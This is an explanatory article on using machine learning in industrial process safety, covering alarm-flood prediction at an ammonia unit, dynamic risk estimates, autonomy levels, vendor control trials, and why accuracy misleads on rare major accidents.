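# Machine learning and human oversight in industrial safety management when risks are uncertain

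## How industrial plants manage safety and where machine learning enters

In plants that handle dangerous substances or large amounts of energy, safety management is the continuing work of finding hazards, judging risks, choosing and maintaining protections, and learning from events. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Companies now use machine learning to predict equipment failures, rank risks and advise control room operators, and in some cases to adjust equipment directly. People disagree about how much of safety management it can take over, because the worst accidents are rare, records of them are incomplete, and every model depends on choices that people made.

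*A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Chattering Alarms* (Tamascelli, Arslan and colleagues, 2020) uses alarm records from an ammonia unit. The unit makes hydrogen from methane and combines it with nitrogen at high pressure and temperature to produce ammonia, much of which becomes fertiliser. Methane and hydrogen can burn or explode, ammonia is toxic, and some of the substances in the process are corrosive. The site holds enough hazardous material to count as "upper-tier" under European law, the class for the largest quantities.

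### Major accidents and everyday injuries

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, defines a major accident as an event such as a large emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments on the site, involves a dangerous substance, and seriously endangers people or the environment. A ruptured pipe in the ammonia unit that sends a toxic cloud over the fence would be a major accident, while a fitter slipping on the unit's stairs and breaking a wrist would be an everyday injury. Safety managers have to prevent both, but they have different causes, and success in preventing one is poor evidence about the other.

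An accident at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's rate of everyday injuries had been falling, and the company took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too, according to a statement reported by CBS News from the panel that later investigated its refineries. *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*, in EHS Today, relates the panel's definition of process safety as the prevention of leaks, over-pressures, corrosion, equipment malfunctions and similar problems. The panel also warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily show that all is well, and can breed complacency (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). This warning applies to any method that learns from records, because a plant may have thousands of records of minor injuries and none of the kind of accident that would destroy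 it.

### Control, alarms and barriers

Suppose one vessel in the ammonia unit holds liquid ammonia and must not get too full or too empty. The normal control system reads a level sensor and continuously adjusts a valve to keep the level near its target, as much for production as for safety. If the level rises past a high limit, an alarm sounds, and a control-room operator (the person who monitors and controls the plant) has to find out why and respond. If the level passes a second, very high limit, the safety instrumented system automatically brings the plant to a safe state. Engineers keep this system separate from normal control, with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve, because one stuck sensor could otherwise disable both the controller and the shutdown. Standards grade such systems by how dependable they must be, in steps called safety integrity levels.

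Safety barriers are measures that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. They include the alarm together with the human response to it, the automatic shutdown, the relief valve on the vessel, the gas detectors around it and the emergency plan for the neighbourhood. Any one of them may fail, and the plant's safety depends on them not all failing at once.

Alarms are the barrier that depends most visibly on people, and having too many can easily make them ineffective. A new alarm cost around $1,000 to install on an analogue panel, but digital control systems have made the cost trivial, so plants have accumulated alarms. Industry guidance summarised by Tamascelli and colleagues recommends that one operator console receive no more than about six alarms an hour on average. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for instance more than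 ten in ten minutes. Much of a flood consists of chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly within a short time and provide no new information.

In September 2017, a total power outage forced an emergency shutdown of the ammonia unit. *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response* (Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues, 2021) reports that there were often more than 1,000 alarms a day in the weeks around the shutdown. That is more than 40 an hour, around seven times the guideline if one console received them all. Ten of the plant's 194 alarm sources produced over 80% of the records. Poorly ranked alarms and an excessive alarm rate contributed to the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, which injured 26 workers.

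### Putting risk into numbers

Quantitative risk analysis breaks the question "how dangerous is this plant?" into scenarios, and gives each scenario a frequency and a consequence. Some invented figures for the ammonia unit show the arithmetic. A pipe that carries liquid ammonia leaks badly once in 1,000 years. When it does, the shut-off valve fails to close one time in 50. The wind blows towards an occupied building a quarter of the time. The frequency of the whole scenario is then

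0.001 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.000005 per year,

or once in 200,000 years. A separate calculation of how the cloud spreads might put the consequence at ten deaths. The analyst repeats this for every scenario that anyone has thought of, and the results together describe the risk.

In Seveso III, "risk" means only the likelihood of a specific effect. Most engineers use the word as the National Academies do in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Whether once in 200,000 years is good enough is a separate question. The Academies call the socially acceptable level "tolerable risk" and say it is set through dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public.

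A traditional risk analysis is a document, so it can become outdated as the plant changes. Dynamic risk analysis tries to keep the estimates current by using risk indicators, which are regularly updated numbers that people take as signs of how risk is changing. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's executives to adopt new indicators of safety performance. Nicola Paltrinieri's chapter in Le Coze and Antonsen's *Safety in the Digital Age* lists typical indicators, including equipment failures, the maintenance backlog, overtime worked and emergency exercises held.

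Paltrinieri also describes how such numbers are used in a risk estimate. Analysts weight each indicator and combine those that bear on the same barrier. They use the result to update the probability that the barrier fails, and then the frequency of the accident. In the invented example, suppose that overdue maintenance on the shut-off valve raises its estimated failure probability from one in 50 to one in 10. The scenario's frequency then rises fivefold, to once in 40,000 years. Someone has to decide how many overdue jobs justify that change, and the weights are a known weakness. One proposed use of machine learning, from Paltrinieri and co-workers, is to train a model directly on the indicators, which removes the need for hand-built weights.

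### How a model learns from labelled examples

Most of the systems discussed here use supervised learning. The developer assembles past cases, each with a set of features (what was known at the time) and a label (the output the model should give). *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (Xu and Saleh, 2020) denotes the features by X and the label by Y, and describes training as finding a function f such that f(X) is close to Y. Developers usually then freeze the function, because a model that kept changing in service would be much harder to vouch for.

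Tamascelli and colleagues wanted to predict when a control-room operator's response to an alarm in the ammonia unit would fail. They had 26,473 alarm events from July to November 2017, with features including the instrument that raised the alarm and the type of alarm. They labeled an event "yes" if an operator acknowledged the alarm and the same instrument raised another within 30 minutes, and "no" otherwise. Only 119 events were labeled "yes".

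They trained the model on two thirds of the records, 17,649 events, of which 78 were "yes". The model combined a simple linear formula with a neural network (layers of weighted sums, each passed through a non-linear function), and training adjusted both together. They held out the remaining 8,824 events, of which 41 were "yes", for testing, because a sufficiently flexible model can almost memorize its training cases, and reproducing those would not show that it can handle new ones.

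For each held-out event, the model produced a probability of "yes". Somebody has to set the decision threshold, the probability above which the system raises a flag. At the customary 0.5, the model flagged four events, two of them correctly, and missed 39 of the 41 it should have flagged. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.012 without changing the model, it flagged 110 events, including about nine in ten of the 41, but roughly two in three flags were false. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed event does compared with the effort of checking a false flag. Specialists measure this trade-off with recall (the share of real events flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are right).

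The nine-in-ten figure probably overstates the model's performance, because the researchers found the low threshold by trying values on the held-out events, so those events no longer gave an independent test of it. More than 96% of the plant's alarms also fell within the month of the outage, so most of the test events came from the same upset as most of the training events. The result therefore describes the model's performance during that month. The researchers ask for trials on live data before anyone relies on the model.

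### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a change in the data

In the example of the leaking ammonia pipe, years of weather records may show exactly how often the wind blows towards the occupied building, but nobody can know in advance which way it will blow on the day of the leak. This is aleatory uncertainty, the variation that remains even when people understand a process well. More weather data would make the figure of one quarter more precise, but the wind direction on any given day would still be uncertain.

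Now suppose that the pipe runs under insulation and that nobody has looked beneath it for ten years. The pipe is already either sound or badly corroded, and an inspector with the right instrument could find out which the same day. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, data or understanding is called epistemic. The distinction matters because the two kinds call for different responses. A plant manages aleatory uncertainty by building in margins and barriers, but it can often remove epistemic uncertainty by paying to get the missing knowledge, provided that someone realises it is missing. A single predicted probability of, say, 2% does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it.

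Distribution shift is a change that makes the data a model receives in operation differ from the data it was trained on. For example, deposits might build up on the level sensor in the ammonia vessel over a year, until it reads lower than the true level. A model trained on readings from the clean sensor would keep producing probabilities with the same apparent precision, even though a given reading now corresponds to a higher true level. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) lists sensor degradation among the causes of such drift, along with changes in how a plant runs.

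### What a plant can delegate

Adelard, a British consultancy, wrote that report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the United Kingdom's nuclear regulator. It sets out four levels of autonomy. At the *information* level, the system supplies material and people interpret it. At the *advice* level, it suggests actions, which a person must actively accept. At the *limited control* level, it takes simple actions of narrow scope, such as moving one actuator or changing a setting up to a fixed limit, while a person watches and can veto them. At the *full autonomy* level, it plans and carries out complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

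The scale isn't specific to nuclear sites, and it fits the ammonia unit well enough. But it measures only how independently a system acts. That is the wrong measure for two other parts of safety management, performing a safety function and deciding what risk is acceptable.

| Task | Example in the ammonia unit | What the machine would take over | Adelard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing records | Sorting ten years of incident reports by cause | Reading and counting | Information |
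| Advising a person | Marking the alarms most likely to return | The first view of what deserves attention | Advice |
| Limited control | Trimming a flow within fixed bounds | Small, frequent adjustments | Limited control |
| Autonomous control | Restarting the unit after a shutdown | The plan as well as the actions | Full autonomy |
| Performing a safety function | Shutting off the feed at the very high level | A protection that other people count on | None of its own |
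| Deciding what risk is acceptable | Running for a week with a gas detector out of service | A judgement about other people's exposure | None |

The meaning of "taking over" differs from row to row. With records, the machine takes over labour. *AI and safety management* (Marsden and Steyer, 2025) lists the processing of large volumes of reliability data and free-text incident reports among the expected benefits. Errors in this work can affect the plant only through someone who reads the results, though omissions can be hard to notice. Adelard classes predictive maintenance one level higher, as advice. A maintenance planner can usually check a fact against another source, but the reasons behind a recommendation to leave a pump alone until spring are much harder to check.

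Once a system acts, the main question is how much it can do. If a valve physically cannot open beyond a safe flow, engineers can show that every possible output of the model is harmless without knowing why the model produced any of them. They mostly cannot make this argument for fully autonomous systems, because nobody can list every sequence of actions such a system might take. Adelard expects that, until assurance methods improve a good deal, these systems will be confined to uses with no safety significance or to settings where outside constraints limit what can happen. It advises developing assurance methods for lower levels of autonomy first. It also discusses monitors, which are separate devices that watch a model and intervene.

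The shutdown at the very high level only closes one valve, so it would rank no higher than limited control on a scale of autonomy, yet it may be the last automatic protection before ammonia escapes. It does not need machine learning, because "if the level passes this limit, close the valve" is a complete rule. Adelard remarks that where engineers can write down the correct decision for every input, conventional software or hardware is likely to be the better choice. Machine learning can help a safety function only where no such rule exists, for example in recognising a dangerous combination of readings when none of them is alarming by itself. In those cases it is also hardest to show that the system is right.

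Whether a risk is acceptable is not an event in the records that a model can learn to predict. A developer could train a model on past decisions to keep running with a detector out of service, but it would predict what managers used to accept, and what managers had come to accept was a large part of the problem at Texas City. The law also places the duty to keep the plant safe on the company or person it names, the duty holder, and no level of autonomy changes that by itself.

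Three positions have formed on how far delegation should go.

- **Delegate more to the machine:** machine learning draws more accurate lessons from accident and plant data than older methods can, as Xu and Saleh argue, so more of the judging and acting should pass to it as it proves itself.
- **Use it to support human decisions:** the techniques are worth having, but as tools that assist people who understand their limits, which is Paltrinieri's view in Le Coze and Antonsen.
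- **Do not rest safety on prediction:** the data on rare disasters are too thin to carry that weight, so a plant should depend on protections that work whether or not anybody saw the accident coming.

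## The case for giving safety tasks to machine learning

The argument for delegating more begins with the limits of human attention. Control-room operators follow hundreds of readings, often at night, and during an upset the alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them, as they did at the ammonia unit. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), control systems have handled steady running for decades, but operators have to take over when a plant leaves its normal state, and they now do so with too few colleagues and more complicated processes.

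Software doesn't tire, and it can watch far more than a person can. The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' trade body, makes this case in BIC Magazine. ExxonMobil analyses live video from its refineries and alerts staff to hazards. Marathon Petroleum flies a leak-detection system along its pipelines, which the trade body claims is more sensitive and accurate than a human observer. The trade body gives no error rates and still wants skilled people alongside the software. But even a mediocre detector may be an improvement where nobody is watching the camera feed.

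Records of a failed valve inspection, a near miss on the same line and a proposal to raise that line's pressure may sit in three databases, each with a different owner. In *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, Shah (2026) argues that software agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) can link such records and reveal patterns that people would otherwise miss.

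Some advocates also distrust human judgement of risk even when people are rested and well informed. In *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, ExxonMobil researchers Tewari and Paiva (2022) note that safety performance in several heavy industries has stopped improving much. They attribute this partly to people, with their usual biases, still making most of the critical decisions. The plateau is weak evidence for that explanation, because traditional safety programmes may have used up the easy gains, a possibility they also raise. They propose a model that keeps recalculating the risk.

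### Updating a risk estimate as the plant changes

Seveso III requires an upper-tier site to review its safety report at least every five years, but a valve can start sticking the day after a review. Advocates propose dynamic risk analysis to address this. The example of the leaking ammonia pipe, with some more invented figures, can show how it works.

Analysts begin by choosing indicators that bear on one barrier, here the shut-off valve. Suppose they use overdue maintenance and failed sensor checks, and score each from 0 (as good as it gets) to 1 (as bad as the site would tolerate). This month maintenance scores 0.6 and sensor checks score 0.2. The analysts think maintenance matters more, so they give it a weight of 0.7 and the sensor checks 0.3. The combined score is

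0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

They now need a rule that turns the score into a probability of failure. One simple rule assigns one failure in 100 demands to a score of 0 and one in 10 to a score of 1, and lets equal steps in the score multiply the probability by equal amounts:

0.01 × 10^0.48 ≈ 0.03.

The original study expected the valve to fail one time in 50, and the estimate is now about one in 33. The frequency of the whole scenario becomes

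0.001 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0000075 per year,

or about once in 133,000 years instead of once in 200,000.

Indicators are only indirect evidence about the valve, while a test of the valve is direct. Bayesian updating combines the two. It starts from an existing estimate and shifts it as evidence arrives, by less if the estimate already had a lot of evidence behind it. Suppose the analysts trust the figure of 0.03 as much as they would trust 100 tests with three failures. Maintenance crews then test valves of this type 20 times, and two fail. The new estimate is

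(3 + 2) / (100 + 20) ≈ 0.042,

which puts the accident at about once in 96,000 years. If the analysts had trusted the earlier figure only as much as ten tests, the same two failures would have pushed the estimate to about one in 13. The amount of trust is a human choice, like the weights.

Software can update frequency estimates every night for every barrier and thousands of scenarios, which no team on a five-year cycle will do. But it only updates the frequencies of scenarios already on the list, so it doesn't account for a leak that nobody thought of.

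Tewari and Paiva built a model of this general kind for everyday injuries. It uses incident reports, near misses and safety observations, which are notes by workers and inspectors on safe or unsafe conditions. Staff sort these into categories such as protective equipment or barricades. They also grade both the harm each incident did and the worst harm it could have done, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 5 (several deaths). The model treats incidents and observations as signs of an underlying danger that nobody can measure directly, so a run of bad observations can raise its estimate of that danger before anyone is hurt. Each day, the model updates the previous day's estimate using the new records.

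The risk score of a category is its expected loss per day:

s = Σ c(j) × E[N(j)].

Here N(j) is the number of incidents of grade j in a day, E[N(j)] is its expected value, and c(j) is the loss assigned to that grade. Tewari and Paiva set the losses at 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for grades 0 to 5, and call the values rather arbitrary. Suppose a category averages one grade 1 injury every 50 days and one death (grade 4) every 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Its score is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and a third of that comes from the risk of death.

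The researchers would also let the software decide where to send a limited number of safety observers each day, at least in workplaces too large for managers to do this well by hand. They validated the method in a simulated workplace and then ran it on records from large maintenance projects at a petrochemical plant. The second test showed that the method could handle real volumes of data, but it did not show that fewer people got hurt. The researchers exclude process and equipment risks because, in their view, engineered safeguards usually deal with those. The model therefore covers only everyday injuries, which were a poor guide to major accidents at Texas City.

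### Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

The advocates' best example of machine learning running equipment, rather than estimating risk, is a plant at Yokkaichi in Japan. It makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and has to separate it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since April 2022. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance, and conventional automatic controllers had not been able to maintain it.

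Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, used reinforcement learning. As Xu and Saleh explain, such an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and searches for the course of action that earns the most reward over time. Trial and error is dangerous on a column full of flammable hydrocarbons, so the engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the algorithm there. They checked the resulting model against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months before the engineers connected the model to the valves, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

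Yokogawa (2022) reports that the model then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that people had to do little more than watch. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the model ran the column for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the system has now run for more than four years without model-related problems.

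All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, and their accounts do not quite agree. In 2023 Yokogawa said the same model had stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified, and cited this as a sign of robustness. According to Yokogawa's later case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new version of the model started work in April 2022, after a shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the engineers changed the model after the same shutdown that Yokogawa had cited as a sign of its robustness.

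The software took over a narrow task. The model sets two valves, within limits that engineers wrote as rules, to keep the level within about 5% of its target, which is limited control on Adelard's scale. As far as the companies' accounts show, the independent protections stayed in place. Yokogawa reports that the project relied on the plant's existing interlocks (devices that block or stop an action when conditions are unsafe). It also reports that the control system works together with emergency shut-off and fire protection equipment, and that staff had a plan for an AI malfunction. Plant staff also mention their safety instrumentation and say they can stop the model and return to normal control. During the trial, though, some operators phoned to ask whether they were allowed to do so. Sakura's principle was that the model "was never the only safety barrier".

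Four years without a failure is limited evidence of safety. If failures occurred at a constant average rate of 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of a clean four-year record. The record therefore cannot rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence. Such a rate may be acceptable for a controller backed by an automatic shutdown, but it would be far too high for the shutdown itself. The safety benefit that the companies claim is also indirect. They say that operators make fewer manual entries, so they have less stress and fewer chances to make mistakes. This is plausible, but the companies' published figures cover steam and product quality, not safety.

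Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm for a larger application. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents control the removal of acid gases, which typically include toxic hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10 to 15% less use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and much less manual intervention. These initial results come from an evaluation that was still running. The company again says that the installation uses the existing plant's safety functions, but doesn't specify which.

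In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi calls safety very challenging and says that the company checked the Yokkaichi model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability. According to the company's case study, the Yokogawa manager who proposed the trial and the plant's head of production engineering had served together on the committee that wrote guidelines of this kind for the ministry. Both know the subject well, but a check against their own guidelines is not independent scrutiny.

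### Assistants that forecast trouble

Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, has concentrated on the control-room operator's console. On 19 March 2026 it launched the Experion Operations Assistant, which uses language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write it) to analyse past plant data and live readings and warn operators of approaching trouble (Honeywell, 2026). The company claims that in pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm incident would have happened. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) repeated the company's figure in April but did not measure it independently.

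TotalEnergies has given more useful detail about its own pilot, on a delayed coker at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. A delayed coker heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. When a disturbance cuts the steam supply, pressure falls, a steam-driven compressor may trip, and the unit shuts down and has to burn off gas. With enough warning, operators can first cut the steam to less important equipment. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) and *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) report talks that two TotalEnergies engineers gave at Honeywell events.

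| Use | What the software supplies | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Steam disturbances | A warning that pressure is about to dip | Five dips forecast by November 2025, 12 minutes ahead on average; 10 to 18 minutes by June 2026; operators acted on at least two alerts |
| Coke drums | The state of each drum in its cycle of filling and emptying | 75% accuracy; TotalEnergies dropped it |
| Heater cleaning | A forecast of when to clear coke from the heater tubes | Correct on the one event tested by November 2025; about 75% accuracy by June 2026 |
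| Alarm guidance | Past occurrences of an alarm and the best response | Covers more than 300 instrument tags; still under evaluation |

The engineers reported how many pressure dips the software forecast, but not how many it missed or how many alerts were false alarms, so the reports don't contain enough data to estimate recall or precision. The drum and heater models, used on the same unit, both had 75% accuracy, but this was more useful for one job than the other. TotalEnergies dropped the drum model because the moment to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model. It sees promise in the heater model, which serves a cleaning cycle of about a month, so a forecast can be off by some hours and still help a planner.

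In this case the software took over early detection, and people still decided what to do about the steam. Honeywell did not mention the safety instrumented system at the launch. Software that only advises gives nobody a reason to remove that system, but the company has not confirmed that it was left unchanged.

In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, whose agents can act on the operator's behalf to resolve a developing problem (Honeywell, 2026). The company says the product would help plants cope with the retirement of experienced staff by letting newer operators work with something like a veteran's knowledge. Honeywell's head of process automation says that it brings autonomous control rooms into production. The evidence so far is a proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, where Borouge still plans to "further demonstrate" the potential. Borouge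 claims in *Honeywell Powers Industry First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) that trials in live production indicated a potential efficiency gain of up to 20%.

Neither company has said publicly how the agents relate to the safety instrumented system. Digital Refining's *Honeywell awarded four contracts worth $40m by Borouge* (2013) lists Honeywell's Safety Manager among the products ordered for Ruwais, so the complex presumably has a dedicated safety system. The 2013 order doesn't show how the engineers connected the systems in the trial.

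### Language models in hazard studies

Advocates would also like help with work done before a plant runs, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team searches systematically for ways the plant could depart from its design. The team divides the plant into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each quantity in each section. For "more flow" in the line that fills the ammonia vessel, they ask what could cause it (a valve stuck open), what would follow (an overfilled vessel), which barriers exist (the alarm and the automatic shutdown) and whether those are enough. Twenty sections, with five quantities per section and six guide words per quantity, require 600 such discussions. People tire during a task that long, and it looks well suited to a language model because the inputs and results are largely text. The model could draft the table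 of findings for the team, or redo it whenever someone proposes a change to the plant.

Some researchers are asking whether a HAZOP study needs a team. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites a 2025 article in *Safety Science* by Qi and colleagues, who ask in its title whether large language models can automate HAZOP "without human intervention". A convincing experiment would give the same drawings to a model and to experienced teams, and count the real hazards each overlooked. The number of rows a model produces is a poor measure of its performance, because a hazard missing from the table may never get a barrier.

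*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) is narrower than a HAZOP, but it tests an ability that hazard work needs, which is seeing danger in a combination of readings. Iqbal gave five language models 60 scenarios, six times each, for a total of 1,800 calls, with randomness in the answers set to the minimum. When a single sensor was over its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1. When several sensors were high together but each remained under its own limit, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning. Their scores ranged from 0 to 0.208 on one question about these cases and from 0 to 0.592 on another. Iqbal describes all of these scores as near zero, although 0.592 is not.

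This counts against the advocates' case, because the models did well where an ordinary alarm is enough and badly where machine learning would add something. But Iqbal only compared different kinds of scenario and did not measure how experienced operators would judge the same readings. The models were also general-purpose, and a model trained on a plant's own sensor records might do better.

### The argument from general progress

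The advocates' most obvious answer to Iqbal is that the models were old. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both date from 2024, and Llama 3.1 8B was small even then. Much stronger models were available by late 2026. The length of task that the best general-purpose models can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling in a matter of months, and a chemical plant built today may run for 30 years. Advocates therefore argue that rules excluding software from safety tasks because of what it could not do in 2024 will look foolish well before the plant closes.

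This is a good reply to anyone who treats a benchmark score as a permanent limit. It does much less to justify handing over a safety function. People who track this progress usually report the length of task that a model completes half the time, or 80% of the time. The standards for safety instrumented systems start from a different place. For a function that acts only when needed, the lowest safety integrity level allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each level above it is ten times stricter. Suppose a component that works 80% of the time replaced the shut-off valve in the ammonia example. The scenario's frequency would be

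0.001 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.00005 per year,

or once in 20,000 years, ten times as often as with the original valve. At 50% it would be once in 8,000 years.

An advocate can object that the 80% refers to long and difficult tasks, that the same models do far better on short ones, and that several models could check each other. If five models each independently missed a danger one time in five, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 times. But independence is a strong assumption, since Iqbal's five models came from five different developers and still failed on the same kind of scenario.

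To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 representative demands in a row without a failure. For less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Rapid progress in machine learning makes this harder, because each new model is in effect a new device and the count starts again. A plant could freeze one version and test it thoroughly, but the case for using that version would then rest on its test results, not on how quickly later versions improve.

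Progress in machine learning is a stronger reason to use it where a competent person checks the output before anything depends on it, as with a first draft of a HAZOP table. Even people who sell the technology tend to limit their claims in similar ways. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that two executives from industrial software businesses, speaking on a panel, expected AI to speed up decisions and optimisation but not to replace process control systems or models built from physics and chemistry. They added that North American companies are more cautious than those in the Middle East, partly because earlier digital experiments had fallen short of expectations.

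## The case for machine learning as support for human decisions

Nicola Paltrinieri, a safety researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has helped build several models of the kind that advocates of delegation want to rely on. He argues in *Are We Going Towards "No-Brainer" Safety Management?* (2023), his chapter in Le Coze and Antonsen, that plants should use these models, but only to help people decide. Safety management would be a "no-brainer" if the machine were wholly responsible for keeping people and equipment safe. He thinks industry is nowhere near that point and will not reach it soon.

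Paltrinieri's main reason is that a trained model moves uncertainty rather than removing it. A plant can fail in endlessly many ways, and nobody has all the information needed to predict which failure will come next. When a model is used, he argues, that uncertainty lies in the choices people made when they built it, such as how they sorted the records and where they set the parameters. The model can still appear to have removed the uncertainty, because it produces an answer for every case it receives. A more flexible model doesn't avoid the problem, because it usually brings extra assumptions.

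This makes doubtful judgements harder to find. In the example of the leaking ammonia pipe, the analyst wrote down that the shut-off valve fails one time in 50, and a colleague who knew the valve could object. If a trained model replaces that estimate, the corresponding judgement may be a default setting in software, and the colleague may never hear of it.

Paltrinieri illustrates the argument with three cases. In each, he compares a simple linear model with a deep neural network, which can also capture effects that depend on several inputs at once.

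### Three prediction tasks

In one case, the models predict whether a release of hazardous material killed nobody, 1 to 10 people or 10 to 100. The records they use cover 8,972 events from 1916 to 1992 and come from MHIDAS, an accident database that the UK Health and Safety Executive launched in 1986. The models make their predictions from each record's set keywords for facts such as the substance, the type of event, the part of the plant where it began and its causes. Every record describes an accident that happened, so the models estimate how bad a release is, not how likely one is. Paltrinieri, Patriarca and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons from past hazardous events*, had tried both types of model on this database and warned that users must select and adapt a model with care.

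Another case concerns a floating oil and gas drilling rig that has no anchors. Computer-controlled thrusters keep it above the well, and a pipe called the riser connects it to the equipment on the seabed. In a "drive-off", the thrusters push the rig the wrong way and the riser tilts. Beyond a certain angle, the riser can damage the wellhead or the valves that seal the well. The operator on duty should stop the thrusters and disconnect the riser. If that fails, an automatic system disconnects it at the last safe position.

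The models use risk indicators for the previous three months to predict whether the frequency of wellhead damage is rising or falling. These indicators include failures of thruster controls and sensors, the operator's hours in a simulator, and the share of time when more than one operator was watching. *Learning about risk* (Paltrinieri, Comfort and Reniers, 2019) used a neural network, and *Meta-learning for Safety Management* (Paltrinieri, Patriarca and colleagues, 2020) used a linear model.

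The researchers simulated all of the rig data, including 30 years of indicators and the damage frequency that the models had to predict. For the hardware indicators, they used the usual "bathtub" pattern, in which equipment fails often when new, seldom in mid-life and often again in old age. For the other indicators, they relied on expert judgement.

The last case returns to the 26,473 alarm events from the ammonia plant. Here the models predict whether an alarm will chatter within the next hour. They receive the time of the alarm, its source and type, the measured value and several other details. To label the past alarms, Tamascelli and colleagues took each alarm, found its repeats in the following hour and measured the gap r, in seconds, between one occurrence and the next. The chattering score is

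ψ = Σ P(r) × 1/r,

where P(r) is the share of gaps that last r seconds. The score is therefore the average of 1/r over all the gaps. An alarm that repeats every 20 seconds scores 1/20 = 0.05, and the researchers counted any score of 0.05 or more as chattering.

Very short gaps dominate this average. If an alarm repeats after 4 seconds and then once more after 10 minutes, its score is (0.25 + 0.0017) / 2 ≈ 0.13, well over the limit, although three alarms in ten minutes would bother hardly anyone. The researchers acknowledge that a couple of alarms less than five seconds apart can be enough to exceed the limit, and they want a more reliable score. Until they have one, a model can match the labels perfectly and still misidentify nuisance alarms.

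### Accuracy, precision and recall

A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways, which the test of the linear model on the rig data shows. The researchers trained it on 160 records and held out 79. In 39 of these the model predicted a rising risk and the risk was rising (true positives, TP). In 26 it correctly predicted a falling risk (true negatives, TN). It gave 10 false alarms (false positives, FP) and missed 4 real increases (false negatives, FN). Three measures summarise these counts:

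Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 65 / 79 ≈ 0.82

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 39 / 49 ≈ 0.80

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 39 / 43 ≈ 0.91

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. The other two measures leave out the true negatives, which matters a great deal when nearly every case is a negative. Paltrinieri reports these results for the three cases:

| What the model predicts | Linear: accuracy | Linear: precision | Linear: recall | Network: accuracy | Network: precision | Network: recall |
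|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no deaths | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Release with 1 to 10 deaths | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Release with 10 to 100 deaths | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rising risk of wellhead damage | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Chattering alarm | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Both models have their highest accuracy on the deadliest releases, but they identified none of them. Releases that kill 10 to 100 people make up about 1% of the database, or roughly 10 in every 1,000. A model that answers "no" every time gets the other 990 right, so its accuracy is 990 / 1,000 = 0.99. It identifies none of the 10 deadly releases, so its recall is 0 / 10 = 0. Both models had in effect learned to answer "no" every time. A manager who saw only the accuracy might buy the software to identify these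 releases, which it cannot do.

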